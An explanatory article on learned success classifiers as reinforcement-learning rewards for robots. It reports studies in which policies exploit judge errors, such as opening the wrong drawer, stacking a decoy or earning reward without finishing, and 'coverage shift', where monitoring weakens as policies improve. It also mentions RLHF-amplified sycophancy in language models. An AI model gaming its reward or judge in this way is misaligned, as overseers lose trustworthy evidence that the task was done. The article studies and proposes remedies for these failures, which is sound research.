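# Learned success classifiers as rewards in reinforcement learning: how hard negatives make the classifier and the policy change together

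## How a success classifier becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. After the machine acts, it receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase its total future reward. The rules of a board game supply the reward, but a robot in a workshop has no such rules, so engineers who want to score its work automatically must usually build a separate vision system or add sensors for each task. A common alternative is to train a second model, called a success classifier, on pictures of finished and unfinished work and use its output as the reward.

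When a classifier's output is used as the reward, it shapes the robot's behaviour, which in turn affects the images the classifier receives. Early in training, most failures are obvious. Later, when the robot nearly succeeds, its failures look much like successes and are harder to classify than the images the classifier was first trained on.

### The loop and the classifier

A robot arm might, for example, be given the instruction "put the red cube in the tray". At each step, perhaps ten times a second, the control program receives a state s, here the camera images and the arm's position. The policy is the learned rule that uses the state to choose an action, such as a small movement of the gripper. The action leads to a new state and a reward. One attempt at the task is an episode, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly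 below 1, so earlier rewards count more. The algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

The success classifier D(s, c) estimates the probability that state s fulfils instruction c. If the instruction is to put the red cube in the tray, the classifier is trained on positives, which are images with the red cube in the tray, and negatives, which are images without it there. An image of the red cube at the far end of the table is an easy negative. Images of the red cube balanced on the rim of the tray, or of a blue cube inside it, may be hard negatives, which are failures that the classifier scores nearly as high as successes. Whether a negative is hard depends on both the image and the classifier, so an image can stop being hard once the classifier has learned to reject it.

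### Two training losses

Most success classifiers train on binary cross-entropy. With the label y equal to 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, the loss on one image is

L = −[y log D(s, c) + (1 − y) log(1 − D(s, c))],

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.9 for a true success, 0.05 for the cube at the far end of the table and 0.8 for the cube on the rim. With natural logarithms the losses are 0.105, 0.051 and 1.609, and the average is 0.589. The single hard negative accounts for nine tenths of the total. A classifier that output 0.5 for everything would have a loss of 0.693, so this one looks barely better than a coin toss although it ranks all three images correctly.

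The other common choice is a contrastive loss called InfoNCE, which comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). Here the model gives each pair of state and instruction a score f(s, c), which can be any real number, and has to pick the one matching state s⁺ out of K candidates:

L = −log [exp f(s⁺, c) / Σ exp f(sᵢ, c)],

where the sum runs over all K candidates, the match included. (Some papers, among them *Rethinking InfoNCE* (2021), use K for the negatives alone, which makes K + 1 candidates.) With four candidates, a score of 2 for the match and 0 for each of the others, the match receives a probability of 0.711 and the loss is 0.341. If a cube on the rim with a score of 1.8 replaces one of the easy candidates, the loss rises to 0.737. Guessing at random gives log 4, or 1.386.

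A loss value means little without the number of candidates, K. Adding four more easy candidates, each with a score of 0, would raise the first loss from 0.341 to 0.666 with no change in the model. The 2018 paper also used K when it showed that log K minus the average loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between the two things being matched, which is how much one reveals about the other.

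### From probability to reward

A probability between 0 and 1 is not yet a reward. Four conversions are common, and they treat the same classifier output very differently:

| D(s, c) | log D | −log(1 − D) | Logit: log D − log(1 − D) | 1 if D > 0.85, else 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.01 | −4.60 | 0 |
| 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.11 | −2.20 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | 2.30 | 2.20 | 1 |
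| 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.61 | 4.60 | 1 |

The log-probability is most sensitive to changes in D where success is unlikely. A policy that moves the cube from a state with D = 0.01 to one with D = 0.10 earns 2.3 more reward per step, so it can receive guidance long before its first success. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), Singh, Yang and colleagues observed that log-probabilities often increase smoothly on the way to the goal. They also warned that neural networks tend to switch abruptly between "failure" and "success", which removes this guidance. To address this, they used mixup, which trains the classifier on blended pairs of images and their labels. An image made of 70% success and 30% failure gets the label 0.7, which encourages the classifier to change its output gradually.

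The log-probability reward also has a derivation in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which treats success as an uncertain event and the reward as the logarithm of its probability. Adding up log D over an episode then corresponds to wanting the event at every step. That suits balancing on a unicycle, but the cube only has to arrive in the tray once. For tasks like the cube's, the paper derives a second rule, in which the value of a step is log(D + (1 − D)e^Q), where Q is the value of the rest of the episode. If D is 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 over three steps, the plain sum is −4.71. The second rule gives −0.08, which is the logarithm of 0.919, the probability of at least one success if the steps are independent.

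The sign of the reward also matters, because an episode that ends normally brings no further reward. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, which deals with imitation learning, where a classifier compares a policy's behaviour with an expert's. The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so every extra step adds to the return, and finishing the task stops the reward. In their example, the expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal. Another policy steps back from the second state to the first and repeats the approach before finishing. With their classifier outputs and a discount factor of 0.99, the detour's return is about 37% higher than the direct route's. In the cube task, the equivalent would be a gripper that keeps carrying the cube up to the tray and away again.

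The log-probability has the opposite bias. It gives a negative reward at every step, which favours speed but also favours any other way of ending the episode, such as knocking the cube off the table if that stops the attempt. The logit can take either sign, and *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) concludes that such real-valued rewards avoid both biases. Kostrikov and colleagues were less confident, because at the start of training the classifier easily tells an untrained policy from an expert, so nearly all the logits are negative and policies learn to end episodes early. Both positions can be right, since a reward that can take either sign may still be mostly negative early in a run. Kostrikov and colleagues proposed also learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of fixing it at zero.

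### Thresholds and the end of an episode

The thresholded reward is 1 when D is above a chosen value and 0 otherwise. A cube held over the tray and a cube still on the table both get 0, so a policy that has never succeeded has nothing to learn from. But small fluctuations in the classifier's output no longer affect the reward unless they cross the threshold. The expected return is also easy to interpret. If the episode stops at the first reward of 1 and there is no discounting, it is the probability that the classifier accepts some state in the episode.

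Episodes commonly end when the classifier detects success. In the online experiments of *Robometer* (2026), a general-purpose robot reward model, an episode counts as a success and ends when the success probability exceeds 0.6; otherwise it ends after 240 steps. *CriticHack* (2026) describes the accompanying reward. Each step's reward is −1 plus a progress estimate between 0 and 1, except that the −1 becomes 0 on the step where the model detects success. A policy that leaves a cube halfway to the tray, with a progress estimate of 0.5, therefore receives −0.5 per step until the episode ends. Without the −1, it would receive 0.5 per step for leaving the cube there.

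When the classifier's acceptance ends the episode, a false positive (a failure it accepts) is worse than an equally frequent false negative (a success it rejects). *RoboStep* (2026) compared the two errors in simulated manipulation tasks, where a check after each step decides whether the robot moves on to the next. Policies succeeded in 94.0% of attempts when the check made no errors, 66.0% when it rejected 30% of completed steps, and 21.8% when it accepted 30% of incomplete ones. The robot can try again after a false negative, but after a false positive it earns a bonus and moves on with the step undone. This multi-step design probably explains part of the gap, though a false positive that ends an episode is just as hard to undo.

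The risk of false positives is a reason to set the success threshold well above one half. *VLAW* (2026) used a fine-tuned vision-language model as the judge and found its direct yes-or-no answers too optimistic. Counting an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives. A higher threshold also rejects more real successes, which slows learning, and on a hard task it may leave the policy with no reward at all.

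### The standard robot recipe

Two software systems from Sergey Levine's group at the University of California, Berkeley, made this approach routine on real robots. The first, SERL (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), combines a reinforcement learning algorithm, a robot controller and tools for learned rewards. The paper gives the reward as the log-probability of success. SERL's *real franka* guide describes the thresholded version, in which a wrapper around the robot environment returns 1 if the classifier accepts the current image and 0 otherwise.

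For each task, a person first gave 20 demonstrations by steering the arm with a 3D mouse. The algorithm draws half of every training batch from the demonstrations and half from the robot's own experience, which helps because the reward is almost always 0. Training took 20 minutes for inserting a component into a circuit board, 31 minutes for routing a cable, and 105 minutes for a pair of policies that move an object between two bins and back. All three tasks reached 100 successes in 100 trials. Only the cable and bin tasks are evidence for learned classifiers, because the circuit-board task used a hand-written reward based on the arm's position.

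Its successor, HIL-SERL, added human corrections during training. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe the classifier recipe in enough detail to copy:

1. An operator steers the robot through the task about ten times and presses a button whenever the task is complete. Images recorded at those moments become positives and the rest negatives, typically 200 and 1,000. This takes around five minutes.
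2. A small image network, a ResNet-10 already trained on ordinary photographs, turns each image into features. A two-layer network on top learns to separate the classes with cross-entropy loss, in 100 training iterations.
3. The team looks for false positives and false negatives and, where needed, collects more examples of them.
4. Reinforcement learning starts, with 20 to 30 demonstrations and the classifier's 0/1 output as the reward. A person takes over the arm when it gets stuck, often at first and less as the policy improves.

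The classifier can use different cameras from the policy. For plugging in a USB connector, the policy used two wrist cameras and a side camera, while the classifier used only the side camera. Reported classifier accuracies ranged from 95% to 99% across tasks. The policies reached 100% success on every task, mostly within 1 to 2.5 hours, while imitation learning averaged 49.7%. For one task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, a person rather than a classifier judged success at the end of each episode.

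A classifier accuracy of 95% can be too low for a reward, because it is measured on single images and an episode has a hundred or more. If a classifier wrongly accepted just 1% of failure images, and these errors were independent, an episode of 100 failed steps would have a 63% chance of at least one false success. This calculation is crude because real errors cluster in similar-looking images, but it shows why step 3 matters and why accuracy on images from a human operator is a weak guide to how the reward will perform.

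Later users of the recipe have put more effort into the negatives. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) trained one classifier for each of four assembly tasks, with about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives for each, and set the threshold at 0.85. They deliberately recorded hard negatives, including half-inserted parts, parts seated at an angle and a memory module touching the wrong slot. They say these examples reduced false positives and made the reward considerably more reliable, but they did not report a run without them.

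### Success classifiers and progress models

A success classifier estimates whether the task is done, while a progress model estimates how far an execution has advanced. A red cube halfway to the tray might have a success probability of 0.02 and a progress value of 0.5. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 reward models and sorts them by what their output means, because outputs of the same form can stand for different quantities. Some models, such as Robometer, produce both estimates. According to Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, Robometer passes its success output through a sigmoid function and a threshold. A separate output spreads probability over ten levels of progress, and the average is the progress value. A progress value gives the policy a signal to improve on before its first success, but does not by itself determine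 when to stop.

### Frozen and jointly trained classifiers

A frozen classifier stays unchanged while the policy learns. Johannsmeier and Narang say that theirs is frozen, and the HIL-SERL recipe also trains the classifier before reinforcement learning begins. A jointly trained classifier is updated in alternation with the policy. In the algorithm of Fu and colleagues, which SERL also offers, each round runs the current policy, trains the classifier to separate the user's success examples from the states the policy has just visited, and then updates the policy on the new reward. A classifier that takes its negatives from the policy is called a discriminator. Joint training is meant to keep the policy from exploiting states that a frozen classifier would wrongly accept, by using those states as negatives. However, it also uses states the policy reaches as negatives when the red cube really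 is in the tray.

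## What happens to a fixed classifier as the policy improves

A frozen classifier's accuracy can change during training because the policy determines which images the classifier receives. When the classifier's output is the reward, training favours every outcome with a high score, including failures that the classifier scores too highly. Even when the policy is trained on another signal, some kinds of failure disappear faster than others, and those that remain may be the hardest to recognise.

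### How training selects a classifier's errors

Fine-tuning often limits how far a policy moves from its starting point. A common objective is to maximise

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting policy, π is the new one and E[r] is the new policy's average reward per attempt. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much the two policies differ in the attempts they are likely to make, and β sets the cost of that difference. A large β keeps the new policy close to the old one. If π could be any probability distribution over attempts, the best one would have an exact formula. For an attempt τ,

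π(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. This solution goes by the name of exponential tilt.

Suppose a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. At first it succeeds in 17% of attempts, opens the wrong drawer in 14% and achieves little in the other 69%. With illustrative scores for the three outcomes and β = 0.5, the tilt works out as follows:

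| Outcome | Before | Score | exp(score/β) | Before × factor | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.842 | 34% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.627 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.029 | 41% |

The success rate doubles, so training appears to work. The wrong drawer also becomes much more common, although the classifier scores it below success. Both outcomes score far above the average attempt, which earns 0.38, and both replace other failures. When β is large, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its mean reward exceeds the mean over all attempts, regardless of whether success scores higher than the wrong drawer.

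*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same rule for language models, where a reward learned from human preferences may favour answers that agree with a user's false belief. (Its β is the inverse of the one used here, so a large value means strong optimisation.) The formula for the change in a behaviour's frequency contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is its starting frequency. A failure that almost never occurs under the starting policy therefore becomes only slightly more frequent under gentle optimisation, even if it scores well. The paper also shows that mean rewards become a less reliable guide as optimisation gets stronger, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores.

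The drawer example shows this if we swap the top two scores, so that the wrong drawer gets 0.80 and success gets 0.75. At β = 0.5 the success rate still rises, to 31%. At β = 0.02 it falls to 9%, and the wrong drawer accounts for nearly all the rest. A flawed classifier that improves a policy under light optimization can therefore make it much worse under heavier optimization.

### The drawer experiment

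*CriticHack* tested this account on a simulated drawer task. The robot must open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open and serves as a distractor. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot fails the task and the upper drawer ends up more than 20 mm further open. These labels come from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which the reward models do not receive.

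The starting policy, trained only on demonstrations, was a diffusion policy, a neural network that produces a short sequence of movements by removing noise from random numbers in several steps. The researchers then fine-tuned it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 40 rounds of 126 attempts. In the main runs, the reward was Robometer's success probability at the last of eight video frames. Other runs used RoboReward-8B, a model that grades attempts from 1 to 5, or Robometer's published recipe of progress rewards and automatic stopping. As a control, they ran the same training with the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward.

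They evaluated each resulting policy on 512 simulated attempts. They also ran some of the policies, without further training, on a real Franka robot arm with a matching cabinet, using 120 trials per condition.

| Training reward | Success, simulation | Wrong object, simulation | Success, robot | Wrong object, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
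| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not run | not run |
| Robometer's recipe | 22.9% | 25.2% | not run | not run |
| Simulator's measurement | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

All three learned rewards raised both success and wrong-object failures. The control raised only success, so the added failures can't be explained by practice with drawers making a robot pull more of them. Each of the five Robometer runs increased wrong-object failures by at least 9 percentage points, while no control run increased them by more than about 4. After three further runs with each reward, the gap in wrong-object failures between the two was 8.3 ± 3.3 points, and the control policies also succeeded more often. On the real robot the gap was 14.2 points (95% interval about 4 to 25), but there were too few trials to show which reward gave more successes.

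A second starting policy, already trained with both learned rewards, showed a smaller effect in the same direction. The researchers compared the same simulated scenes before and after Robometer training. Across five runs, 302 attempts changed from other failures to successes, and 189 changed from other failures to wrong-object failures. Only about 50 attempts changed in each direction between successes and wrong-object failures. The tilt predicts this pattern when successes and wrong-object failures both grow by replacing low-scoring failures.

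Stopping an attempt when Robometer detects success does not solve the problem. On drawer attempts from a related experiment, Robometer's estimated probability of success exceeded the recipe's threshold of 0.6 in 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of true successes. A robot following the recipe would be more likely to stop and be rewarded after opening the wrong drawer than after opening the right one.

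*Robometer* had documented the same fault in RoboReward, which often gave the highest score when the robot moved something other than the target bowl. During online training, RoboReward produced 45 false positives and only 6 true positives. Robometer produced 18 true positives and no false positives on that task, but its lack of false positives evidently did not carry over to drawers.

### Why a good ranking score hid the fault

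A common test of a reward model is its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks respectable. But the figure is a weighted average over kinds of failure:

AUROC = λ · A(success, wrong object) + (1 − λ) · A(success, other failure),

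where each A is the AUROC against one kind of failure and λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. Here λ was 72 out of 424, or 0.17. Robometer separated successes from other failures well (0.914) but hardly separated them from wrong-object failures (0.539). Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

Something close to that happened with the second starting policy. Across nearly 21,000 attempts by that policy and policies trained from it, the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures was 0.372, so these failures usually scored higher than successes. The overall AUROC was still 0.813. Of the 16 attempts with the highest Robometer scores, 13 were wrong-object failures.

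To find the cause, the researchers scored the same videos again with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, average scores fell below 0.02, so Robometer does respond to the kind of task. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.75) than attempts that opened the top one (0.60). RoboReward-8B made the same mistake by a smaller margin. Neither model reliably connects the words "top" and "middle" to the right drawer. A test set will rarely reveal this error if it consists mostly of failures in which no drawer moves.

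### Predicting the failure before training

The tilt can be computed from the starting policy's attempts alone, so it can be used to make predictions before training. *CriticHack* tested this on a task where the robot must stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stands nearby. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations that stacked the decoy half the time, and it mostly chose a cube by its position. When it stacks the decoy, it does so instead of stacking the target, so the useful comparison is between the mean scores of these two outcomes. The many attempts that stack nothing can be left out.

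Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from the lower of the two starting positions, at least when the decoy was nearly the same red as the target. With that decoy in the lower position, stacks of the wrong cube averaged 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55, so the researchers predicted that wrong stacks would become more common. Training on Robometer's scores raised them from 20% to 69% of attempts, while training on true success eliminated them. With the two cubes swapped, the researchers predicted no increase. Wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero, and success reached 88%. The last test put the target back in the upper position but alternated between the near-red decoy and a blue one. Robometer scored stacks of the blue cube very low, so stacking the upper cube scored better on average across the two decoys. The researchers again predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell to zero while success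 reached 84%.

The same method can be used to check a candidate reward. The user runs the starting policy once, labels each outcome, scores every attempt with the reward, and sees whether the suspected failure has a higher mean score than the attempts it can replace. This check was right in all nine of the paper's main comparisons, and seven of those predictions were made before training. It needed 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with the 5,040 attempts in a single training run. Its main weakness is that somebody must think of the failure beforehand, because the check can only compare categories that someone has defined.

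The tilt, which reweights the starting policy's attempts, predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For Robometer on the drawer task, it predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The measured rises over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. For another reward on the second starting policy, it predicted a 33-point rise in success, about twice the real gain. One reason for such gaps is that reweighting can only change how often old behaviours occur, while fine-tuning a whole network can also create new ones.

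Predicted changes matched measured changes more closely in a restricted version of the experiment, where the network stayed frozen and training changed only how often the policy used each of 24 fixed noise sequences. Over 26 settings, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 29 settings tried, so the effect is common but not inevitable. Some of these runs showed the collapse that the tilt predicts under strong optimisation. In one drawer run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

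### Removing the reward for the wrong object

If the fault comes from credit for moving the wrong object, the repair must remove that credit. After each simulated attempt, the researchers returned every object that the instruction did not name to its original position, rendered the eight frames again and scored them with the same Robometer model. An upper drawer that the robot had wrongly opened now appeared closed, so opening it no longer looked like progress. The mean score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean score of successes barely changed.

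Training on these re-rendered frames brought drawer success to 31.3% and left wrong-object failures at 16.0%, almost the same as training on the simulator's measurement. On the real robot, wrong-object failures were 10.8%, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks disappeared. When the researchers re-rendered the frames without moving anything back, wrong-object failures still grew, so the improvement came from the reset. The method needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore and edit a scene, so it suits policies that train in simulation and then move to a real robot.

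Several simpler remedies did not work. Optimising the policy less only slowed the growth in wrong-object failures, because they rose alongside success at every checkpoint. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" made the ranking worse. Withholding the reward whenever an object not named in the instruction moved by more than 1 mm reduced successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts, because nearly all successful attempts also nudged another drawer.

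A small success classifier trained only for this task did work. It was trained on 384 labelled attempts, three quarters of which came from policies in earlier development runs, and it scored wrong-object failures below average. Using its output as the reward to train the second starting policy raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. However, it needed labelled attempts, which a general-purpose reward model is supposed to make unnecessary.

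### When the reward rises and success never comes

Success improved in the drawer task, but reward exploitation can also occur without any success. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in Assemble-Nut, a task in which a simulated robot must pick up a nut and place it on a peg. A general vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, received the video after every step and returned 1 if it classified the task as complete and 0 otherwise. Over five training runs, the reward from the model increased, but the policy never completed the task.

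The model's outputs on expert demonstrations help explain this. The researchers cut the demonstrations into clips that ended at different moments. The model accepted 5.3% of clips in which the nut was not yet on the peg, often because the robot had just picked it up, but only 0.6% of clips in which the task was complete. Although the false positive rate was only 5.3%, an unfinished attempt was about nine times as likely to earn a reward as a finished one, so a policy that learned to finish the task would have earned less reward.

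Demo2Reward tries to fix this by rewriting the model's instruction before policy training, without changing the model's weights. A second vision-language model receives the current instruction, its error rates, a labelled demonstration and five misjudged clips, and proposes a new wording. The system keeps the new wording if it improves the true negative rate plus 0.01 times the true positive rate, so avoiding false positives matters far more than detecting successes. The search takes 100 steps and is run ten times from different starting points, partly because it can get stuck on wordings that make the model reject everything.

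For Assemble-Nut, the original instruction was to pick up a nut and place it onto a peg. The new one describes the nut as a grey circular object, the peg as a red cylinder, and success as the nut being fully seated "with no visible separation between them". On the demonstration clips, false positives fell from 5.3% to zero and true positives rose from 0.6% to 14.9%. The model still missed most successes, but it no longer rewarded failures on these clips.

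Across four simulated tasks, including Assemble-Nut, policies trained with the rewritten instructions gained up to 40% in success rate over those trained with the original wording. These comparisons don't directly test whether rewriting would fix the earlier run in which the policy exploited its reward, because the model gave a reward at every step in that run but only at the end of each attempt here. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, the rewritten instruction gave about 20% more success than the original after 100 attempts. It did about as well as a hand-written success test, though over only three runs.

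In another nut-assembly task, the rewriting made the classifier much more cautious, cutting false positives from 1.4% to zero and true positives from 33.3% to 6.7%. The policy still learned better, which agrees with RoboStep's finding that wrongly accepting a step does more damage than wrongly rejecting one. A remaining weakness is that all the negatives in the search come from unfinished expert demonstrations. An expert does not put the nut on the wrong peg, so the search never scores an instruction on whether it excludes that mistake. Gumbsch and colleagues also warn that the wording could overfit to the few demonstrations if the visual conditions change.

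### Fewer failures, but harder ones

A fixed judge can miss a growing share of failures even when it has no influence on training. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* with a simulated robot arm that places a 4 cm cube in a tray. They focused on a failure called a hover, where the arm ends the attempt still holding the cube above the tray floor. A low camera at the front films the scene, and the gap beneath the cube is easy to see when the cube is above the tray's 2 cm rim. Once the arm lowers the bottom of the cube below the rim, the rim can hide the gap and make the cube look as if it is resting in the tray.

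The judge was a vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, with a fixed question, camera and threshold. The policy, much simpler than a neural network, was a set of probability distributions over the settings of a scripted controller, such as where to move the cube, how far to lower it and whether to let go. After each round of 100 attempts, the researchers refitted one version of the policy to all its attempts and another, the trained version, only to attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes. A third version never changed. The judge gave a verdict on every attempt, but its verdicts did not affect any of the three versions.

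To describe the results, let b be the share of attempts that end in a hover and c the share of hovers that the judge accepts. The share of all attempts that are accepted hovers is then

m = b · c.

The table gives averages over 20 repetitions with different random seeds, each with 500 attempts per version:

| | No training | Refit to all attempts | Refit to true successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
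| Hovers per attempt (b) | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Share of hovers accepted (c) | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Accepted hovers per attempt (m) | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Share of hovers below the rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |

Training on true successes made hovers about nine times rarer, but the share of hovers that the judge accepted rose by a factor of 1.6. Together, these changes cut accepted hovers per attempt by more than four fifths. The robot therefore fails unnoticed less often (m improved), but the judge catches a smaller share of the failures that still occur (c got worse).

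The judge remained about as good at rejecting hovers in each height band. Without policy training, it accepted 86% of hovers below the rim and 6% of those at or above it. After the policy was trained on successes, the judge accepted 90% and 5%. The mixture of hovers changed because training removed a larger share of the high ones than of the low ones. Applying the judge's original acceptance rates to the new mixture gives an overall rate of 48%, close to the 49% observed across all hovers. Guan and colleagues call it coverage shift when learning changes which failures reach a fixed judge. They caution that the two height bands are coarse and that the judge's response may vary within each.

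A separate test placed hovers at chosen heights in 40 scenes. The judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. It accepted all of the low hovers from an oblique camera and none from a camera directly overhead. Which failures are hard for the judge therefore depends on the camera's position. The original test had included only hovers above the rim, and the judge accepted none of them, so the researchers had recorded no blind spot for this task and camera.

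### How far the tray result extends

The increase in c was 18.9 points, with a 95% interval from 9.7 to 28.1. This estimate is based on few failures, since the trained policies produced only 175 hovers in 10,000 attempts, between 4 and 15 per seed. The share accepted rose in 14 of the 20 seeds, stayed the same in one and fell in five. The average effect is reasonably clear, but its size in any single training run is uncertain.

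The version that refitted to all its attempts learned nothing about success, yet c still rose by 10.3 points, so part of the shift comes from the refitting procedure. Selecting true successes added another 8.6 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 15.8. The starting policy drew heights evenly between 4 and 50 mm, while the refitted policy drew them from a log-normal distribution. The researchers calculated that an ideal log-normal fit raises the share of heights below 20 mm from 35% to 41% before any learning takes place.

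Two more features of the controller probably matter. The procedure capped the probability of releasing the cube at 98%, so even a policy trained only on successes still occasionally held on to it. The controller also drew the height from the same distribution whether or not it released the cube, so as it learned to place cubes lower, the cubes it failed to release also ended up lower. A neural network could choose different heights in the two cases and might not show the effect. Guan and colleagues mention this possibility but have not yet run the experiments that would separate these causes.

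They also note that the result covers one judge, one task and one camera in simulation, and that it is not an independent confirmation because they revised the protocol after seeing earlier data and reused its seed numbers. Their single trial with a diffusion policy could not test the idea because the policy hardly ever hovered. The experiment shows that better performance and weaker monitoring can occur together, but provides little evidence of how often they do.

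The same problem seems to occur with verifiers for language models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic verifiers used in training, reports that one verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. The review adds that tests on a fixed set of answers may understate how often a policy finds false positives it can exploit, although nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

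*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) examines verifiers that check only one of several requirements. Suppose a verifier separates successes from failures of its own requirement with an AUROC of 0.95, but does no better than chance (0.5) on failures of the other requirements. If the other requirements account for 20% of failures, its overall AUROC is 0.86. If the policy learns to meet the verifier's requirement and the other requirements come to account for 80% of failures, the overall AUROC drops to 0.59, even though the verifier is as good at checking its own requirement as before. Retraining it on the policy's current failures could then do harm, because few of those failures violate the requirement it checks. The paper recommends testing such a verifier on a reference set that keeps the older failures.

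### When a flawed judge chooses the training data

Guan and colleagues also ran experiments in which the judge influenced learning by selecting the attempts for each refit. These experiments compare how much the number and the kind of a judge's errors matter. One used a smaller judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, with the tray and the low front camera. In an earlier test, this judge had accepted all 17 cubes lying on the table behind the tray. When it selected the attempts for training, 15.4% of the final policy's attempts left the cube behind the tray, and 75.8% succeeded.

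In a control run, the researchers accepted the same number of successes and failures in each round as the judge had, but picked them at random. Only 1.2% of attempts then ended behind the tray, and success reached 92.8%. This suggests that a policy can learn to exploit errors mainly when they are concentrated on one recognisable kind of failure. The difference between the control and the original run was clear in four of the eight combinations of judge, task and camera, and unresolved in the others. *Checking the Checkers* similarly finds that, for language models, random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse.

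In the worst of these cases, requiring the smaller judge to also accept a view from a second camera raised final success on the tray task from 75.6% to 94.0%, though this took an extra query for each attempt it had accepted. Using a stricter threshold was less reliable. When the same judge's threshold was raised to 0.995 on a stacking task, it rejected about two thirds of the real successes in the test images, and final success fell from 91.4% to 72.8%.

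## Training the classifier on the policy's own states

A frozen classifier keeps rewarding the same false positives however often the policy produces them. VICE (variational inverse control with events), the joint training method that Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains the classifier on those states as negatives. The user supplies only examples of success, so they do not have to guess which failures the classifier will need to recognise.

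### How VICE works

1. The user provides examples of the finished task, such as images of the red cube in the tray. The original version also needs the action that the robot took in each of these states.
2. The program creates an untrained policy and an untrained classifier.
3. The policy runs for a batch of episodes. The program labels every state in them as a negative, without checking any.
4. The classifier trains with binary cross-entropy to separate the user's examples from the policy's states.
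5. The policy trains on a reward computed from the updated classifier.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat for a set number of rounds.

Suppose the policy leaves a cube balanced on the rim of the tray, and the classifier scores this outcome 0.8. Training the policy makes the outcome more common, so the next batch contains many images of it, all labeled "failure". Retraining the classifier on them lowers the score, which reduces the policy's reward for leaving the cube there. The method's weakness is that step 3 also labels real successes as failures.

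### GANs, GAIL and AIRL

VICE adapts an idea from image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. The discriminator learns to distinguish real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator rates as likely to be real. In VICE, the policy replaces the generator and the success classifier replaces the discriminator.

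Raising the classifier's score is harder for a robot's policy than for the generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN can calculate how each pixel should change to raise the discriminator's output and pass that information back to the generator. A policy affects the image only by moving real or simulated objects, so it must learn by trial and error which actions raise the score.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied the idea to control problems. Its method, GAIL, trains a discriminator to distinguish the states and actions in an expert's demonstrations from those of the policy. The discriminator gives high values to the policy's behaviour, the reverse of the convention used here. On most of the harder simulated tasks, the policy reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. It needed about as much practice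 as an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with the true reward, so GAIL reduces the need for demonstrations more than the need for robot time.

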